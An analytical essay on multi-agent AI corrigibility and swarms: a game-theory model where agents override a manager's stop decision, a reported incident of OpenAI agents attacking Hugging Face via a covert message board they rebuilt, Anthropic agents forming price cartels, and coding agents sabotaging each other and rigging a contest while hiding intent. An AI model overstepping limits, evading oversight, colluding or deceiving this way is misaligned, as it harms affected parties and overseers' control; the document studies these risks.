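They start from an earlier model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a single agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to the person, who knows which. On average, acting is worth 0 and waiting is worth 5, because the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one. An uncertain agent therefore has a reason to wait.

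The reason weakens if the person sometimes makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues describe the agent's belief about the action's value by a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, and the person's tendency to err by β. The agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

When σ and β both equal 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. If μ is higher, it is confident enough to act without asking, and if μ is lower, it switches itself off.

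In their main example, two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a manager can stop either. Running both splits the budget, so together they are worth 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each would wait for the manager if the other campaign were off. The table gives the value that the first agent expects, then the value the second expects:

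| | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both wait, the first agent can gain by launching, since 0.41 is more than 0.39. The second agent then also gains by launching, since 0.10 is more than 0.03. Once both launch, neither can do better by changing alone, and no other combination of choices has this property. By waiting, each agent risks the manager running only the other campaign, which that agent expects to do badly. So both override the manager, even though each would expect a better result if both waited.

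Corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of two actions is the sum of their separate values, because the other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does and cancels out of the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues show that small departures from this sum can break the group's corrigibility. For example, if an agent valued its own campaign at 0.40 and running both campaigns added a bonus of 0.15, the total would be 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, and the agent would stop waiting.

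An earlier version of the paper has a simpler example in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues give each country a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act immediately. Waiting together is stable, but so is acting together, because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. The outcome depends on what each system predicts the other will do.

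These results are mathematical and involved no experiments with language models. The agents choose at the same time, can't talk and never revise their beliefs. Communication might let them agree to wait, though Agrawal and colleagues point out that it could also let them mislead each other.

The pair of advertising agents does something that neither would do alone, but it doesn't behave like one agent trying to escape control. A single agent in charge of both campaigns, with the first agent's beliefs, would scrap the second campaign and ask the manager about the first, because that choice gives the highest value it could expect, 0.49. With the second agent's beliefs, it would scrap the first campaign and ask about the second. It would not override the manager in either case. The pair overrides the manager only because two agents with different beliefs make the decisions separately.

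### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working independently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for the answers. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes what OpenAI's researchers said about the attack at a security conference that August.

The agents found an unintended way to leave each other messages, and used it to share methods. They began calling themselves a "swarm". In its written reasoning, one agent gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. No public evidence shows that any of them tried to report or stop the attack.

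OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur under normal safeguards. Outside investigations were still under way when Anderson wrote. The day before OpenAI's talk, the UK AI Security Institute reported a related case in which copies of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had communicated across test runs that were meant to be separate. Anderson considers this coordination less serious.

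### A group aim, imitation or the same disposition

Anderson mentions the possibility that the swarm was an agent with its own aim, and was less well aligned with what people want than its members were. The group's behaviour gives this view some support, since it stuck to one objective and rebuilt its message board after losing it. But every agent had the same test to pass, so each had its own reason to look for the answers. A new copy facing the same obstacle could also have rebuilt the message board without wanting to restore a group.

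Imitation has more direct support, because an agent cited its peers as a reason to continue. Other research also finds that agents follow each other. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reviews studies in which agents gave in to group pressure and minority opinions disappeared over time. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work by De Marzo and colleagues in which whole populations got stuck in states that went against their members' preferences. Such a population does what none of its members would choose, but it isn't pursuing an aim.

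OpenAI believes its training made imitation more likely. It trains agents to work under a coordinating agent, and this may have taught them to defer to other agents generally. But Anderson points out that agents would probably not have found the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so "peers doing it" may have been an excuse for something they were already inclined to do.

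The third explanation is that every copy had the same disposition. Copies of one model often make the same choices, and these copies also had the same task and met the same obstacles. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such markets, sellers undercut each other until the price falls close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

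No single seller could form a cartel, so the group did something its members couldn't do alone. But an instruction to maximise one's own profit is enough to explain the cartel, because a high shared price benefits every seller. Some evidence also links this behaviour to how the individual model was trained. Claude models had formed illegal cartels and lied to rivals in another business simulation, Vending Bench Arena, which Anthropic attributed partly to training meant to help them resist hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

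The three explanations predict different results if someone changes the conditions:

| Change | Same disposition | Imitation | Group aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run each agent with no contact | About as many attacks | Fewer attacks | Fewer attacks |
| Show a lone agent old messages from others | Little change | More attacks | Less effect than live contact |
| Block the method the group is using | Each agent looks for another by itself | Agents copy the first new method they see | Agents divide the search and change method together |

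The last row comes closest to the causal test for a collective agent. The explanations can also be true together. Suppose 10% of agents would attack when alone and 30% would after reading that others had. Among 100 agents, contact would raise the number of attackers from 10 to 30. Twenty of those 30 would attack only because others had, with no group aim involved. Anderson says nobody yet knows how strong this influence was.

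Based on the public evidence, the most likely explanation seems to be that the models share a disposition and also imitate one another. A separate group aim is possible, but so far it isn't needed to explain what the group does.

Anderson also argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents they form from. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more help, so it has more reason to recruit others. Within a swarm, goals that make agents seek influence may spread more, and attempts to shut swarms down will leave behind the most persistent ones. The incident fits the claim about recruitment, since the agents seem to have looked for each other mainly after getting stuck. It doesn't fit the claim about influence-seeking goals, because the swarm kept looking for test answers and never moved to anything larger. In this account, the goal starts with one agent and then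 spreads, so a swarm could become dangerous while pursuing an aim that at least one of its members had from the beginning.

### Three agents and one codebase

A group can also pursue no aim even when each of its agents pursues a clear one. Anthropic asked three copies of the same model to translate the code behind a web service from Python, each into a different programming language. Each copy started with no information about the other two. They had four hours, and Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model it tested.

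The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of the machine, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own. Each agent's behaviour looked directed, because the agent adjusted to whatever the others did and kept working towards its own language. But no single aim would predict what the three did together, since they kept undoing each other's work.

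The three agents were copies with the same dispositions, and all three escalated in similar ways, but they had no shared aim. A shared disposition therefore isn't enough to give a group a shared aim. The OpenAI agents had the same task as well as the same disposition, so they worked toward the same end.

The outcome of the conflict depended on the model. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Even so, the more capable Mythos agents often locked the others out before negotiating. In many of the successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide.

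Some Mythos 5 agents instead agreed to hold a performance contest between their three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it noted that it should not be caught choosing them for that purpose. After it won, the other two agents gave it control of the code. The group now had a single aim, the one the Rust agent had started with, and the other two had abandoned their own users' instructions to accept it.
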